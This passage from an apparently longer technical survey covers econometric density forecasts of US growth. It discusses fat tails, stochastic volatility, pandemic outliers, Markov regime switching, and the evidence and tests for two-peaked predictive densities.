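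Skewness adds 8 points in the last column, but almost nothing when volatility is constant. An ordinary VAR also accounts for most of the left skew in industrial production growth, which is −1.14 in the data but only −0.13 in the residuals, according to Karlsson, Mazur and Nguyen (2022), a revised version of the paper. Kurtosis falls proportionally much less, from 8.4 to 6.6, which is still more than twice the normal value of 3. The 2021 abstract recommended skewness for better predictions in recessions and crises, whereas the revision calls it "a value-added feature" of models with heavy tails.

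Fat tails improve density forecasts of industrial production, but the size of the gain is disputed. In forecasts by Chiu and colleagues from 1970 to 2010, fat tails alone improved the six-month-ahead log score by 35 percent over the simplest VAR. Stochastic volatility alone made it 24 percent worse, and the two together improved it by 29 percent. Point forecasts from the three models were almost equally accurate.

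Much of the difference in log scores comes from late 2008. Industrial production fell by 4.3 percent in September 2008, about 5.5 standard deviations below its average monthly growth. A fall that large should occur about once in 40 million months under a normal distribution, and about once in 2,300 months under a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The three-month-ahead densities with normal shocks gave it practically no probability, while those with t-distributed shocks had left tails long enough to include it. But Chiu and colleagues estimated each density by smoothing simulated outcomes, which is unreliable where there are few of them, so the exact log-score penalty for the normal models is doubtful.

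Karlsson and colleagues calculated the density by a more stable method and found smaller gains for 2007 to 2019. Adding fat tails to stochastic volatility raised the log score for industrial production by 0.06 six months ahead and 0.05 twelve months ahead. These gains are about as large as is theoretically possible if the true distribution is a t with 5 degrees of freedom, since a normal density with the right variance then loses 0.047 on average. Also adding skewness barely changed them. For unemployment, neither fat tails nor skewness improved the log score more than trivially at any horizon, and most versions made it worse. Stochastic volatility raised that score by 0.40 six months ahead.

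Some of the gains came from ordinary months. A t density with 5 degrees of freedom is 23 percent higher at its centre than a normal density with the same variance, so it scores better when growth is close to the forecast. For unemployment three months ahead, the model with fat tails and skewness did slightly but consistently better than the normal one during the expansion, but its relative performance worsened towards the end of the 2007–09 recession.

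Results from other countries are mixed. Chiu and colleagues found that fat tails combined with stochastic volatility fitted best in Canada, but stochastic volatility alone fitted best in Germany and the United Kingdom. For the United Kingdom, the model with fat tails but no stochastic volatility had one-month-ahead errors for the interest rate almost 13 times those of the simplest VAR. Chiu and colleagues attribute these errors to isolated jumps, such as a rise of 4 points in the short-term rate in the summer of 1973, which made the model overestimate how fat the tails were.

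### What the pandemic did to the models

US payroll employment fell by about 15 percent between March and April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly fall. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) studied the effect on a VAR with 16 monthly variables in *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*. An outlier this large distorts forecasts by changing the estimated coefficients, because a model with constant variance gives every month the same weight and penalises squared errors. It is also the starting point of the next forecast, so part of it would carry forward even if the coefficients were correct.

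With data up to April, the constant-variance model's median forecast for May payroll growth was −136 percent at an annual rate, measured in logarithms. With stochastic volatility it was −18 percent, because the model gives April little weight when that month's estimated variance is high. But ordinary stochastic volatility treats any rise in variance as lasting. The estimated standard deviation of payroll shocks jumped from under 10 points to about 60, and the model projected that level into the future. The estimate was still near 20 in September.

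The remedy of Carriero and colleagues combines lasting and one-off changes:

standard deviation this month = (persistent volatility) × o × q

The factor o is usually 1 but occasionally takes a value between 2 and 20. The factor q varies moderately and makes the shocks t-distributed. Both are drawn afresh each month. In this model, the total standard deviation for April was about 90, higher than under ordinary stochastic volatility, but the persistent part peaked at only about 12. The densities for later months were therefore much narrower, though still wider than before the pandemic.

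Other remedies treat the dates of the extreme observations as known. Carriero and colleagues report that Schorfheide and Song leave the pandemic months out of the estimation. Lenza and Primiceri keep them but scale up the variance of all shocks from March 2020. If the standard deviation in a month is ten times its normal level, that month counts for a hundredth as much in estimating the coefficients. The width of later predictive densities then depends on how fast the scale returns to normal. Leaving the months out also keeps them from distorting the coefficients, but it can make the density too narrow, because the model is estimated without evidence on the chance of another such event.

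Carriero and colleagues tested a related method that treats every extreme observation as missing. From March 2020 to February 2021, its total log score for the 16 variables was 740 points lower than that of ordinary stochastic volatility. The model with both o and q scored 225 points higher, but 222 of those points came from the first four months.

Allowing for outliers lowers the model's score in calm times. From 1985 to 2007, it was 42 points below that of ordinary stochastic volatility. The model did better at long horizons, where lasting increases in variance make the ordinary model's densities too wide. Over 1975 to 2017, its CRPS for industrial production matched the ordinary model's one month ahead, and was 4 percent better a year ahead and 12 percent better two years ahead. For unemployment a year ahead, the two models did equally well.

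### The same warning every quarter

If h is drawn independently each quarter, nothing known today helps to predict it. With 5 degrees of freedom and constant volatility, the chance of an outcome at least four standard deviations below the forecast is therefore 0.18 percent every quarter, whether the economy is booming or about to crash. An equally large upside surprise is just as likely.

Over ten years, the chance of at least one such fall is 7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under a normal distribution. That difference matters to a regulator deciding how severe a slump banks should be able to survive, because the decision doesn't depend on when the slump comes. It doesn't help a central bank decide whether to cut interest rates this quarter. To inform that decision, the thickness of the tail would have to change with something observable, as it does in the Pareto method of Adrian, Sasaki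 and Wang, where financial stress can lower the degrees of freedom.

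## What gives a forecast two peaks

A density has a local peak where it is higher than at every point nearby, so it must dip between two peaks. A second peak concentrates extra probability around one extreme outcome, whereas a fat tail spreads a little over many. With a second peak, a deep slump can therefore be more likely than a mild one.

Skewness and kurtosis do not determine how many peaks a density has. An equal mixture of two normal densities with means 2.5 and −2.5, both with standard deviation 1.5, has two peaks but is symmetric, so its skewness is zero. Its kurtosis is 1.9, below the 3 of a normal density, so its tails are thin. A skewed-t density can be very lopsided and fat-tailed but never has a second peak.

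### How far apart two regimes must be

A mixture of two normal densities often has only one peak. If the two have equal weights and equal standard deviations, the mixture has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof. A normal density curves downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward everywhere else. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both densities curve upward at the midpoint, so the mixture has a dip there. If the means are closer than that, both curve downward at the midpoint, and the mixture has its only peak there.

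Unequal weights require a wider gap, because the smaller curve sits on the slope of the larger one and can disappear into it. Let w and 1 − w be the weights, and let D be half the gap between the means, measured in standard deviations. There are two peaks only if D is greater than 1 and

|log(w/(1 − w))| < 2D√(D² − 1) − 2 log(D + √(D² − 1))

| Weights | Gap needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
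| 50 and 50 percent | 2.0 |
| 60 and 40 percent | 2.4 |
| 70 and 30 percent | 2.7 |
| 80 and 20 percent | 3.0 |
| 90 and 10 percent | 3.3 |

Schilling and colleagues show that the combined distribution of men's and women's heights has a single peak, although textbooks often use it as an example of a distribution with two. Young American men average 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of about 2.9 and 2.8, so the means are too close together, relative to the spread, to produce two peaks. Histograms of students' heights often show two peaks anyway, partly by chance. One from 1914 has two peaks although all 175 students in it were men. Samples of macroeconomic data are often no larger, so a second peak in them can also be due to chance.

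### Hamilton's two regimes

The best-known model of recessions as a separate state of the economy comes from Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*. In a linear model a recession is simply a run of bad shocks. In Hamilton's model the economy switches between two regimes, and average growth is positive in one and negative in the other. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the forecaster has to infer it from the data. In its simplest form the model is

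growth(t) = m(s) + e(t)

where s is the current regime, m(s) is average growth in that regime, and e(t) is a normal shock. The regime follows a Markov chain, which means that the probability of switching depends only on the current regime. The predictive density is a mixture of two normal densities, weighted by the probability of each regime next quarter.

The original version also includes four lags of growth, measured as deviations from the regime averages. *Estimating Markov-switching regression models in Stata* (Rajbhandari, 2015) reproduces its estimates for US output from 1952 to 1984. Average growth is 1.16 percent a quarter in expansions and −0.36 percent in recessions, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.77. Expansions last 10.4 quarters on average and recessions 4.1.

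The two averages are 1.98 standard deviations apart, just short of the minimum for two peaks, so even an equal mixture of these regimes would have one peak. Equal weights are also unusual, because they arise only when the forecaster is about 61 percent sure that the economy is already in recession. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out a second peak, since the recession average alone has a standard error of 0.26, a third of a standard deviation of the shocks. The calculation is also exact only if the forecaster knows the regimes of the previous four quarters, because of the lags.

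In later estimates, the regimes are closer together. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) fits the simple version without lags to US GDP from 1947 to 2004. Annualised growth averages 4.62 percent in expansions and −0.48 percent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 3.34. The gap between the means is 1.53 standard deviations, which is too small to produce two peaks whatever the weights on the two regimes.

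The regimes still matter for the forecast. Suppose that a forecaster gives this quarter a 10 percent probability of recession, and growth then comes in at −3 percent. The density at −3 is about ten times as high under the recession regime as under the expansion regime, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of recession to 53 percent. In these estimates a recession continues into the next quarter with probability 0.74, and an expansion turns into a recession with probability 0.08. The probability of recession next quarter is therefore

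0.53 × 0.74 + 0.47 × 0.08 = 43 percent

The mean falls from 4.1 percent in the density for the current quarter to 2.4 percent, and the standard deviation rises from 3.7 to 4.2 points. Switching between two regimes with the same variance thus shifts the density down and widens it, as in growth-at-risk research, without adding a peak.

Other estimates of Hamilton's 1989 model do imply two peaks. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, refitted the model to revised data and found two sets of estimates that fitted better than Hamilton's. When he extended the sample to 1986, Hamilton's estimates were no longer even a local optimum. In the best fit for 1952 to 1994, growth averages −1.55 percent a quarter in the low regime and 0.81 percent in the high one, a gap of 3.2 standard deviations. With that gap, the forecast has two peaks whenever the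 probability of the low regime next quarter is more than about 12 percent.

But this low regime lasts only 1.3 quarters on average, so its peak represents an isolated collapse in output rather than a recession. In another set of estimates that fits almost equally well, the low regime is more likely in only three quarters, in 1958, 1974 and 1980. The low regime resembles the recessions that the NBER dates only when the regimes are too close together to produce two peaks.

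### Switching that depends on financial conditions

With constant switching probabilities, a credit crunch affects the recession probability only after growth has weakened. Caldara, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Growth-at-Risk*, let the monthly switching probabilities depend on two indicators. The financial factor, f, summarises stock market volatility and credit spreads, and the macroeconomic factor, m, summarises production, sales, export orders, unemployment claims and GDP. The probability of moving from the normal regime to the bad one is

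1/(1 + exp(2.69 − 0.23f + 0.25m))

When both factors, f and m, are zero, the monthly probability of entering the bad regime is 6 percent and the probability of leaving it is 11 percent. If f rises to 2 and m falls to −2, the probability of entering rises to 15 percent and the probability of leaving falls to 5 percent.

The model forecasts growth over the next year relative to its ten-year average. When both factors are zero, the normal regime has a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.64, while the bad regime has a mean of −0.99 and a standard deviation of 2.60. Schilling and colleagues also derive the minimum gap between means needed for two peaks when the components have unequal variances, which here is 1.64 points. The actual gap is 1.58, so the density has one peak whatever the regime probabilities, and the bad regime shows up only as a long left tail.

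Under stress the result changes, because growth responds more strongly to both factors in the bad regime. With f at 2 and m at −2, the regime means are −0.03 and −2.65, and the density has two peaks if the probability of the bad regime is between about 39 and 95 percent. The peaks are hard to see, however. At a probability of 70 percent, the dip between them is less than 2 percent below the lower peak.

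Caldara and colleagues emphasise the probabilities of the regimes rather than the number of peaks. In their model, tail risk is high when the forecaster is unsure which regime the economy is in and the regimes imply very different growth. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* (Caldara, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) presents an updated version and shows how fast the probability can change. The probability of the bad regime was 42 percent using data available on 13 March 2020, when markets had fallen but few economic figures had been published, and rose to 94 percent with data up to 2 April.

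Models of this kind need a lot of data. Hamilton recommends constant switching probabilities for most purposes, because the United States had only 11 recessions between the Second World War and 2016, and a detailed model of how they begin can easily fit chance features of the sample. Caldara and colleagues estimate the effect of the financial factor on the probability of entering the bad regime at 0.23, but with so little data the 90 percent interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.42.

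### Bank runs

Regime-switching models describe jumps between good and bad states without explaining them. One explanation is that the economy has multiple equilibria, or several possible outcomes that are each consistent with everyone's expectations. The classic example is the bank run, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled in 1983.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. Its loans will pay 110 at maturity but would sell for only 80 today. If depositors expect each other to leave their money in the bank, each can safely do the same, and the bank survives. If they expect a run, each does best to withdraw at once, because the bank will run out of money before paying everyone. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. But if the loans would sell for 105 today, the bank could repay everyone even in a run, so no depositor would have a reason to join one. The only remaining equilibrium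 would be the one in which depositors stay and the bank survives.

Mark Gertler, Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Andrea Prestipino build this idea into a model of the whole economy, which Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) describe in *Multimodality in Macro-Financial Dynamics*. A run is possible only when banks' balance sheets are weak enough, and it becomes more likely as they weaken further. The trigger is a sunspot, a random event that matters only because people react to it. When a run is possible, the density for growth is a mixture of the densities with and without a run. It has two peaks if the run is likely enough and would cause a deep enough slump.

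### Amplification with a single equilibrium

Other models have only one equilibrium, but small shocks can have large effects once a financial constraint binds. Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov's model, which Hamilton summarises, has two groups, experts and households. Experts use capital more productively, but they can raise outside money only through risk-free debt, so any loss comes entirely out of their own wealth. In normal times the experts hold all the capital.

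In an example of what follows a bad shock, the experts hold capital worth 100, financed by 80 of debt and 20 of their own money. For simplicity, they always keep their assets at five times their own wealth.

1. A shock lowers the value of the capital by 5 percent, to 95. The debt is still 80, so the experts' wealth falls to 15.
2. To bring their assets back to five times their wealth, they must reduce them to 75, so they sell capital worth 20 to households.
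3. Households use this capital less productively, so output and investment fall.
4. Households will buy only at a lower price, which reduces the value of the capital the experts still hold. Their wealth falls again, and they have to sell more.

After an equally large good shock, the experts' wealth rises to 25 and they could hold capital worth 125. But they already own all the capital, so none is left to move to more productive owners. A normal shock of a given size therefore has a larger effect when it is bad.

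A series of bad shocks can leave experts so poor that recovery takes a long time. In the long run, the economy spends most of its time near full efficiency and some of it stuck in a slump, with less time in between. The unconditional distribution therefore has two peaks, but a forecast made while experts are rich can still have only one.

Zhiguo He and Arvind Krishnamurthy's model also relies on a constraint that binds only occasionally. According to Adrian and colleagues, such models behave almost linearly in normal periods but produce strong negative skewness in bad ones. Amplification can therefore lengthen the left tail without creating a second peak. Whether a second peak forms depends on how abruptly the economy's response changes and whether the economy then stays in a slump.

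In a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Samuel Hurtado and Galo Nuño, the economy can return to either of two states after ordinary shocks. In one, banks and other lenders have little debt, and the economy recovers quickly when they lose money. In the other, they are heavily indebted, and such losses bring a long period of low wages and little capital. These states differ from multiple equilibria because the economy's starting point and the shocks it receives determine which one it reaches.

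### From a normal shock to two peaks

A small invented economy shows how normal shocks can produce a two-peaked forecast. Financial conditions F, where higher values mean tighter credit, follow

F(t+1) = 0.8 × F(t) + u(t+1)

where u is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Growth responds one quarter later, and only if conditions pass a threshold:

growth(t+2) = 2.5 + e(t+2) if F(t+1) is at most 1

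growth(t+2) = −2.5 + e(t+2) if F(t+1) is above 1

where e is normal with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose that F is 0.9 today, just below the threshold. Growth next quarter depends only on today's conditions, so its density is a normal curve centred at 2.5. For the quarter after that, the forecaster must consider where F will be next quarter. Its density is normal with mean 0.72, and 29 percent of the probability lies above 1. The density for growth two quarters ahead therefore puts a weight of 0.71 on a normal curve around 2.5 and 0.29 on one around −2.5. These centres are 3.3 standard deviations apart, enough for two peaks at these weights.

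| F today | Chance of passing the threshold next quarter | Mean growth two quarters ahead | Growth-at-risk (5 percent) | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.4 | −0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.9 | −2.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 29% | 1.1 | −3.9 | 2 |

The second peak appears once F exceeds about 0.43. In all three rows the density for growth one quarter ahead is the same normal curve, so a forecaster who looked only that far would see no warning.

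If growth fell in proportion to F, rather than dropping when F passes the threshold, the density would be normal at both horizons. If passing the threshold lowered growth by less than 3 points, which is two standard deviations of e, the density would never have a second peak.

A longer forecast horizon can also add a peak. If F starts at 0, the chance of being above the threshold is 2 percent at first and rises towards its long-run average of 12 percent as the horizon lengthens. The density therefore has one peak at short horizons and eventually two, even though conditions have not worsened.

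### Why two peaks do not imply two equilibria

Adrian and colleagues warn against reading two peaks as evidence of two equilibria, although in the same paper they call the peaks in their own estimates a "good" and a "bad" equilibrium.

The invented economy shows why the inference fails. Its predictive density has two peaks, but only one outcome is possible for any given set of shocks. Consider a second economy with a panic in place of the threshold. Growth falls by 5 points if depositors run, and the probability of a run rises with F exactly as the probability of passing the threshold did. At F = 0.9, it is 29 percent. This economy has two equilibria, yet for every value of F today, its predictive density two quarters ahead is identical to the first economy's. A forecaster therefore could not distinguish the two economies even with an unlimited number of such forecasts and outcomes.

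Economists could better distinguish the two economies after F(t+1) is known but before growth is. In the threshold economy, F(t+1) determines which peak growth will come from, whereas in the other economy that may still depend on what depositors do. But this test works only if economists observe everything that matters for the threshold. If they miss part of it, the threshold economy will also seem to jump for no reason. Hamilton notes the same difficulty with stock prices, where a bubble is hard to distinguish from the effect of news about company profits that investors have and economists do not.

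A model of bank runs need not have two equilibria either. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that it can have just one if depositors have slightly different information about the bank's health. In that equilibrium, depositors run whenever the bank's health falls below a threshold, although they still withdraw because they expect others to.

The evidence on tail risk does not establish what gives a forecast two peaks, because Loria and colleagues reproduced the stronger response of the lower tail in both a threshold VAR and the panic model of Gertler and colleagues.

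Two equilibria do not guarantee two peaks either. If a run lowered growth by only 2 points in the invented economy, the two outcomes would merge into a single peak.

The difference matters for policy. In the bank example, a credible guarantee of deposits removes the reason to run, so it can prevent the slump without the government paying anything. But if lenders are selling assets because they have already lost their capital, a promise to depositors doesn't replace it. A central bank therefore can't tell from two peaks in its forecast which remedy to use.

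### A mean that describes neither outcome

A point forecast usually reports the mean, which can fall in the dip between the peaks when a density has two of them. Suppose the probability of a slump in the invented economy is one half. Mean growth is then zero, at the bottom of the dip. Growth has a 7 percent chance of ending within half a point of zero, compared with a 13 percent chance of ending within half a point of 2.5 and the same chance for −2.5.

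Reporting the most likely value instead can make the forecast jump on almost no news. If the probability of a slump rises from 49 to 51 percent, the peak at low growth becomes the higher one, and the most likely growth rate drops by about 5 percentage points, while the mean falls by only 0.1. A more useful summary gives the two outcomes and their probabilities, such as a 71 percent chance of growth around 2.5 percent and a 29 percent chance of growth around −2.5 percent.

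The same problem arises with bubbles in asset and commodity prices. Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026), in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, study models in which a series climbs faster and faster, then suddenly collapses. During the climb, the predictive density can have one peak for the bubble continuing and another for its collapse, and a point forecast falls between them. They forecast US natural gas prices with a mixture of skewed-t densities, so each component can have its own asymmetry and fat tails.

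## Evidence for two-peaked forecasts of US growth

A model that assumes two regimes or a threshold can produce a second peak because of that assumption. Testing whether US data contain second peaks therefore requires an estimator that doesn't fix the shape of the density in advance. Adrian and colleagues use one in *Multimodality in Macro-Financial Dynamics* to estimate the joint density of next quarter's GDP growth and NFCI, using quarterly data from the start of 1973 to the start of 2019.

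### A forecast built from similar quarters

Their method, kernel density estimation, draws a small bell curve around each past outcome and averages the curves. A past quarter gets more weight if conditions just before it resembled today's:

p(y | x) = [sum over t of K(y − y(t)) × L(x − x(t))] / [sum over t of L(x − x(t))]

Here x is this quarter's pair of values for growth and the NFCI, and y is next quarter's pair. For each past quarter t, y(t) is that quarter's pair and x(t) is the pair from one quarter earlier. K and L are products of normal curves, one for each variable. The predictive density for growth is therefore a mixture of about 184 normal curves, each centred on growth in some past quarter, and L sets their weights.

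The standard deviation of these curves, called the bandwidth, determines how smooth the resulting density is. Adrian and colleagues set it to a constant c times the standard deviation of the variable. A small c gives a jagged density with many peaks, and a large c blurs real peaks together. They use a c of about 0.5, which gives the best log score in out-of-sample forecasts. A textbook rule of thumb for two predictors and two outcomes, c = 1.06 × T^(−1/8), where T is the sample length, gives 0.55 for their data.

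With c at 0.5, a quarter that began with the NFCI one standard deviation from today's value counts 14 percent as much as one that began at today's value. A quarter two standard deviations away counts about one three-thousandth as much. Forecasts draw on many past quarters in calm times but only a few when credit is very tight.

A few quarters can create a peak. Quarterly growth has a standard deviation of roughly 3 points at an annual rate, so each curve has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Suppose one past quarter carries 10 percent of the weight and growth was the same in all the others. By the rule for mixtures of two normal curves, growth in that quarter must differ from the rest by about 5 points to produce its own peak, or by about 10 points if c were 1. The best c also depends mostly on calm quarters, because they supply most of the scores. A bandwidth that suits them may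 be too narrow for the sparse data from crises, where kernel estimates are prone to spurious bumps.

For longer horizons, Adrian and colleagues simulate paths by drawing a pair of values for next quarter from the estimated density, treating that pair as current conditions, drawing the following quarter, and so on. Many such paths give a density for each horizon. Adding up quarterly growth along each path also gives a density for cumulative growth, which may have two peaks even when quarterly growth at the end of the path is close to normal. Output ends lower on a path with three quarters in a slump than on one without a slump, although it may be growing normally again on both.

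### Two crises and two scares

The one-quarter-ahead density is usually close to a normal one. Extra peaks appear in four episodes, all of them times of tight credit.

| Episode | How far ahead the density departs clearly from normal | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to bring down inflation | Four quarters | Yes |
| 1987, the stock market crash | Under two quarters | No |
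| 1998, the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management | Under two quarters | No |
| 2007–09, the global financial crisis | Three to four quarters | Yes |

In 1987 and 1998 the extra peaks were at milder outcomes and soon vanished. The list does not include the recessions of 1973–75, 1990–91 and 2001, so a second peak is a sign of acute financial stress rather than of recessions in general. Only two periods provide evidence that a second peak can accompany a deep slump, and the several quarters within each are far from independent of one another.

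Adrian and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced GDP growth with an index of 85 monthly economic indicators, and when they replaced the NFCI with a European Central Bank index of financial stress. These checks make it unlikely that the peaks come from a quirk of one series, but they don't add any crises to the sample.

To separate the roles of credit and growth, Adrian and colleagues also made forecasts from chosen combinations of the two. When credit is tight, with the NFCI at its 95th percentile, extra peaks appear whatever current growth is, and they can persist up to two years ahead even if growth is at its 95th percentile. When growth is at its 5th percentile but credit is not tight, the density has one peak, and its shape returns to normal after about two quarters. When growth is at its 5th percentile and the NFCI is at its 95th, the density for the next quarter has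 a single peak at a bad outcome, and a second peak at a better outcome appears from two quarters ahead.

Some of these starting points are rare. If growth and the NFCI were independent, both would be in their top 5 percent in fewer than one of 185 quarters on average. The combination is even rarer because tight credit tends to come with low growth. The forecast for a booming economy with very tight credit therefore depends heavily on quarters that only partly resemble it.

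### The forecast from the third quarter of 2008

The clearest example uses data for the third quarter of 2008 to forecast the fourth. The density has two distinct peaks, one with growth near zero and the NFCI near its average, and a worse one with falling output and very tight credit. More of the probability is around the worse peak. At longer horizons, the better outcome becomes more likely, and the two peaks merge three to four quarters ahead.

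One quarter later, the peak at the better outcome had almost disappeared from the one-quarter-ahead density, and it was still nearly absent in the first quarter of 2009. It returned in the second quarter, and by the third the density again had a single peak, at the better outcome. This sequence suggests that the density has two peaks when the economy enters or leaves a crisis, and that in the middle of the crisis a bad quarter is the most likely result.

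This is an in-sample forecast, which matters more for a kernel estimator than for a regression with a few coefficients. The sums in the formula run over the whole sample, including the quarter being forecast, the fourth quarter of 2008. The conditions before that quarter match the forecast's conditions exactly, so its actual outcome gets the most weight and produces part of the worse peak.

### Changing one part of the forecast

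Adrian and colleagues use the 2008 forecast to ask which risk mattered more, tight credit or weak growth. They compute a density impulse response, which traces changes in the whole forecast density, whereas an ordinary impulse response in a linear VAR traces how a shock shifts the mean of later forecasts. They alter the density for the next quarter, simulate later quarters with the estimated model unchanged, and compare the results with the original forecast.

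One experiment moved probability from the worst values of the NFCI in the fourth quarter of 2008 towards the centre, without changing the density of growth in that quarter. In the forecast one quarter ahead, the second peak remained, though with milder credit conditions. It disappeared in the forecast two quarters ahead. Three and four quarters ahead, the bad tails of growth and the NFCI were thinner than in the original forecast.

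They then did the reverse, removing the worst growth outcomes for the fourth quarter and leaving the density of the NFCI unchanged. The extra peaks persisted at every horizon. After three quarters the altered forecast was almost identical to the original.

In the estimated model, extreme credit conditions sustain the risk of a slump, but low growth by itself does not. A central bank could use this result only if its intervention left the past relationship between the NFCI and growth unchanged. If the NFCI predicts growth partly because markets respond early to bad news, calming the markets without changing the news would help less than the experiment implies.

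### Unusual shocks or an unusual response

Adrian and colleagues attribute the two peaks to nonlinear propagation, because a second peak that appears only in a crisis requires a density whose shape changes with conditions. Nonlinear propagation means that the economy responds differently to shocks when credit is tight. To check whether the peaks could instead come from the shocks themselves, which might tend to be either harmless or disastrous, they estimated a linear VAR. They used the kernel method to estimate the density of its errors, so that density could have taken any shape, including one with two peaks. The resulting forecasts for the 2007–09 recession have a single peak. In this model, tight credit shifts the forecast density without changing its shape.

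The comparison rules out only shocks whose distribution is the same in every quarter. An economy that responds linearly to shocks would produce the same forecasts if the distribution of those shocks became two-peaked under stress, as when a bank rescue could either succeed or fail. Data on growth and the NFCI alone can't distinguish this explanation from a nonlinear response to shocks.

### Forecasts made without hindsight

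For an out-of-sample test, Adrian and colleagues started with data up to 1982 and re-estimated the model each time they added a quarter. The quantiles of these forecasts nearly matched those from the full sample, both one and four quarters ahead, but the peaks were less stable. In the third and fourth quarters of 2008, the second peak was mild, and credit conditions became far tighter than that peak implied. The clear two-peaked forecast appeared one quarter later than in the full-sample estimates.

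A one-quarter delay matters because the crisis was at its worst in those months. Still, the result shows that the estimator could produce a two-peaked forecast without the 2008 crisis in its data. Earlier periods of tight credit, especially in the 1970s and early 1980s, had sometimes led to deep slumps and sometimes to quick recoveries, and the estimator combined the two.

A further limit of the test is that Adrian and colleagues used revised data. They also chose the bandwidth by its out-of-sample score, which slightly favours their model in the comparison with others, although the rule of thumb would have given nearly the same bandwidth.

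Adrian and colleagues compared the kernel model's log scores with those of two linear VARs, one with normal errors and one with unrestricted errors. In ordinary times the kernel model scored better at every horizon. During the 2007–09 crisis it scored better two or more quarters ahead but worse one quarter ahead. They explain that extreme quarters strongly influence a linear VAR, which therefore fits a crisis fairly well, whereas the kernel model gives such quarters little probability because they are rare.

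The kernel model had the worse score in the period and at the horizon where its two peaks were most visible. Its better scores elsewhere don't show that a second peak improves forecasts, because the model also lets the variance change with credit conditions, which neither linear VAR does. The scores also cover growth and the NFCI jointly, so part of the advantage may come from better forecasts of the NFCI. A VAR with stochastic volatility would have been a harder benchmark to beat.

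### Peaks in the growth-at-risk regressions

*Vulnerable Growth* found skewed densities with one peak in nearly the same data. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, attribute the difference to the second step of the method in *Vulnerable Growth*, which fits a skewed-t distribution that can have only one peak.

They keep the quantile regressions of *Vulnerable Growth* but estimate 19 of them instead of four, for the 5, 10, 15 and so on up to the 95 percent quantile. They then turn the quantiles into a density almost directly:

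1. If the estimated quantiles cross, put them in ascending order.
2. Spread the 5 percent of probability between each pair of neighbouring quantiles evenly over the gap. The height of the density there is 0.05 divided by the width of the gap.
3. Below the 5 percent quantile, use the tail of the normal curve that passes through the 5 and 10 percent quantiles. Do the same at the top with the 90 and 95 percent quantiles.

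The density is high where quantiles are close together and low where they are far apart, so it has two peaks if they bunch in two places. An invented example shows how tight credit can cause this. Suppose there are three pairs of neighbouring quantiles, one near the bottom, one in the middle and one near the top. When the NFCI is 0, the quantiles in each pair are 0.4 points apart, so the density is 0.125 in all three places. In the middle pair, the coefficient on the NFCI is 0.8 higher for the upper quantile than for the lower one, while in each of the other pairs the two coefficients are equal. When the NFCI rises to 2, the middle gap widens to 2 points and the density there falls to 0.025, while it stays at 0.125 near the bottom and top.

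The regression models every quantile as a linear function of the NFCI, so it estimates the shape of the predictive density in a crisis from all quarters, including calm ones. This gives it more data than the kernel method has. But the few quarters with very tight credit strongly influence the slopes, and if the true relationship is nonlinear, the fitted quantiles may bunch or spread in the wrong places.

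In a working-paper version of the study, Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2023) tested how well each method recovers a known density. They simulated 100 observations from five densities and measured each estimate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density, which is its average loss in log score.

| True density | 19 quantiles used directly | Skewed-t from four quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.02 |
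| Negatively skewed | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Skewed with fat tails | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Two peaks | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Three peaks | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The flexible method loses no accuracy when the true density has one peak and gains a lot when it has more than one. The skewed-t does not improve with more data when the true density has two peaks, and its divergence is still 0.31 with 1,000 observations.

The simulated task was easier than forecasting GDP because the two peaks were at least five standard deviations apart, further than the regimes in any of the estimates of Hamilton's model described earlier. The simulations also had no predictors, so all 100 observations came from the two-peaked density. In US data, only a small share of quarters had tight credit.

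### Testing for a second peak

Adrian and colleagues identify peaks by inspecting plots, while Mitchell and colleagues use Hartigan and Hartigan's formal dip test. The test compares a forecast's cumulative distribution with the closest one that has a single-peaked density. The largest gap between the two is the dip, and a large dip is evidence of more than one peak. The dip expected by chance depends on the shape of the single-peaked density, so Mitchell and colleagues use a version of the test that adjusts the critical values.

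They checked the test on simulated data. The table shows how often it found more than one peak at the 5 percent level.

| Observations | Normal density, 19 quantiles | Normal density, 99 quantiles | Two-peaked density, 19 quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34% | 65% | 91% |
| 50 | 12% | 32% | 86% |
| 250 | 0% | 0% | 94% |

With 25 observations, a third of the normal densities appeared to have an extra peak, and using more quantiles made the problem worse. With 250, the false peaks disappeared. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that false peaks are a danger only in very small samples, and their own sample, from 1973 to 2015, has 172 quarters. This is less reassuring for forecasts made in a crisis than for those made in ordinary conditions, because the crisis estimates depend heavily on perhaps a dozen or two stressed quarters.

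For US growth, the test rejects a single peak much more often when the predictors include the NFCI than when past growth is the only predictor, and the rejections are most pronounced during recessions. This agrees with the kernel estimates, so the result doesn't depend on one way of smoothing. However, the two studies use almost the same quarters, so their findings are not independent.

The test results also change quickly from quarter to quarter outside recessions, so a forecaster watching for second peaks would see them appear and disappear. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the NFCI may be a weak predictor, in which case small movements in it can cause larger changes in the shape of the density.

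### The same tail, with or without two peaks

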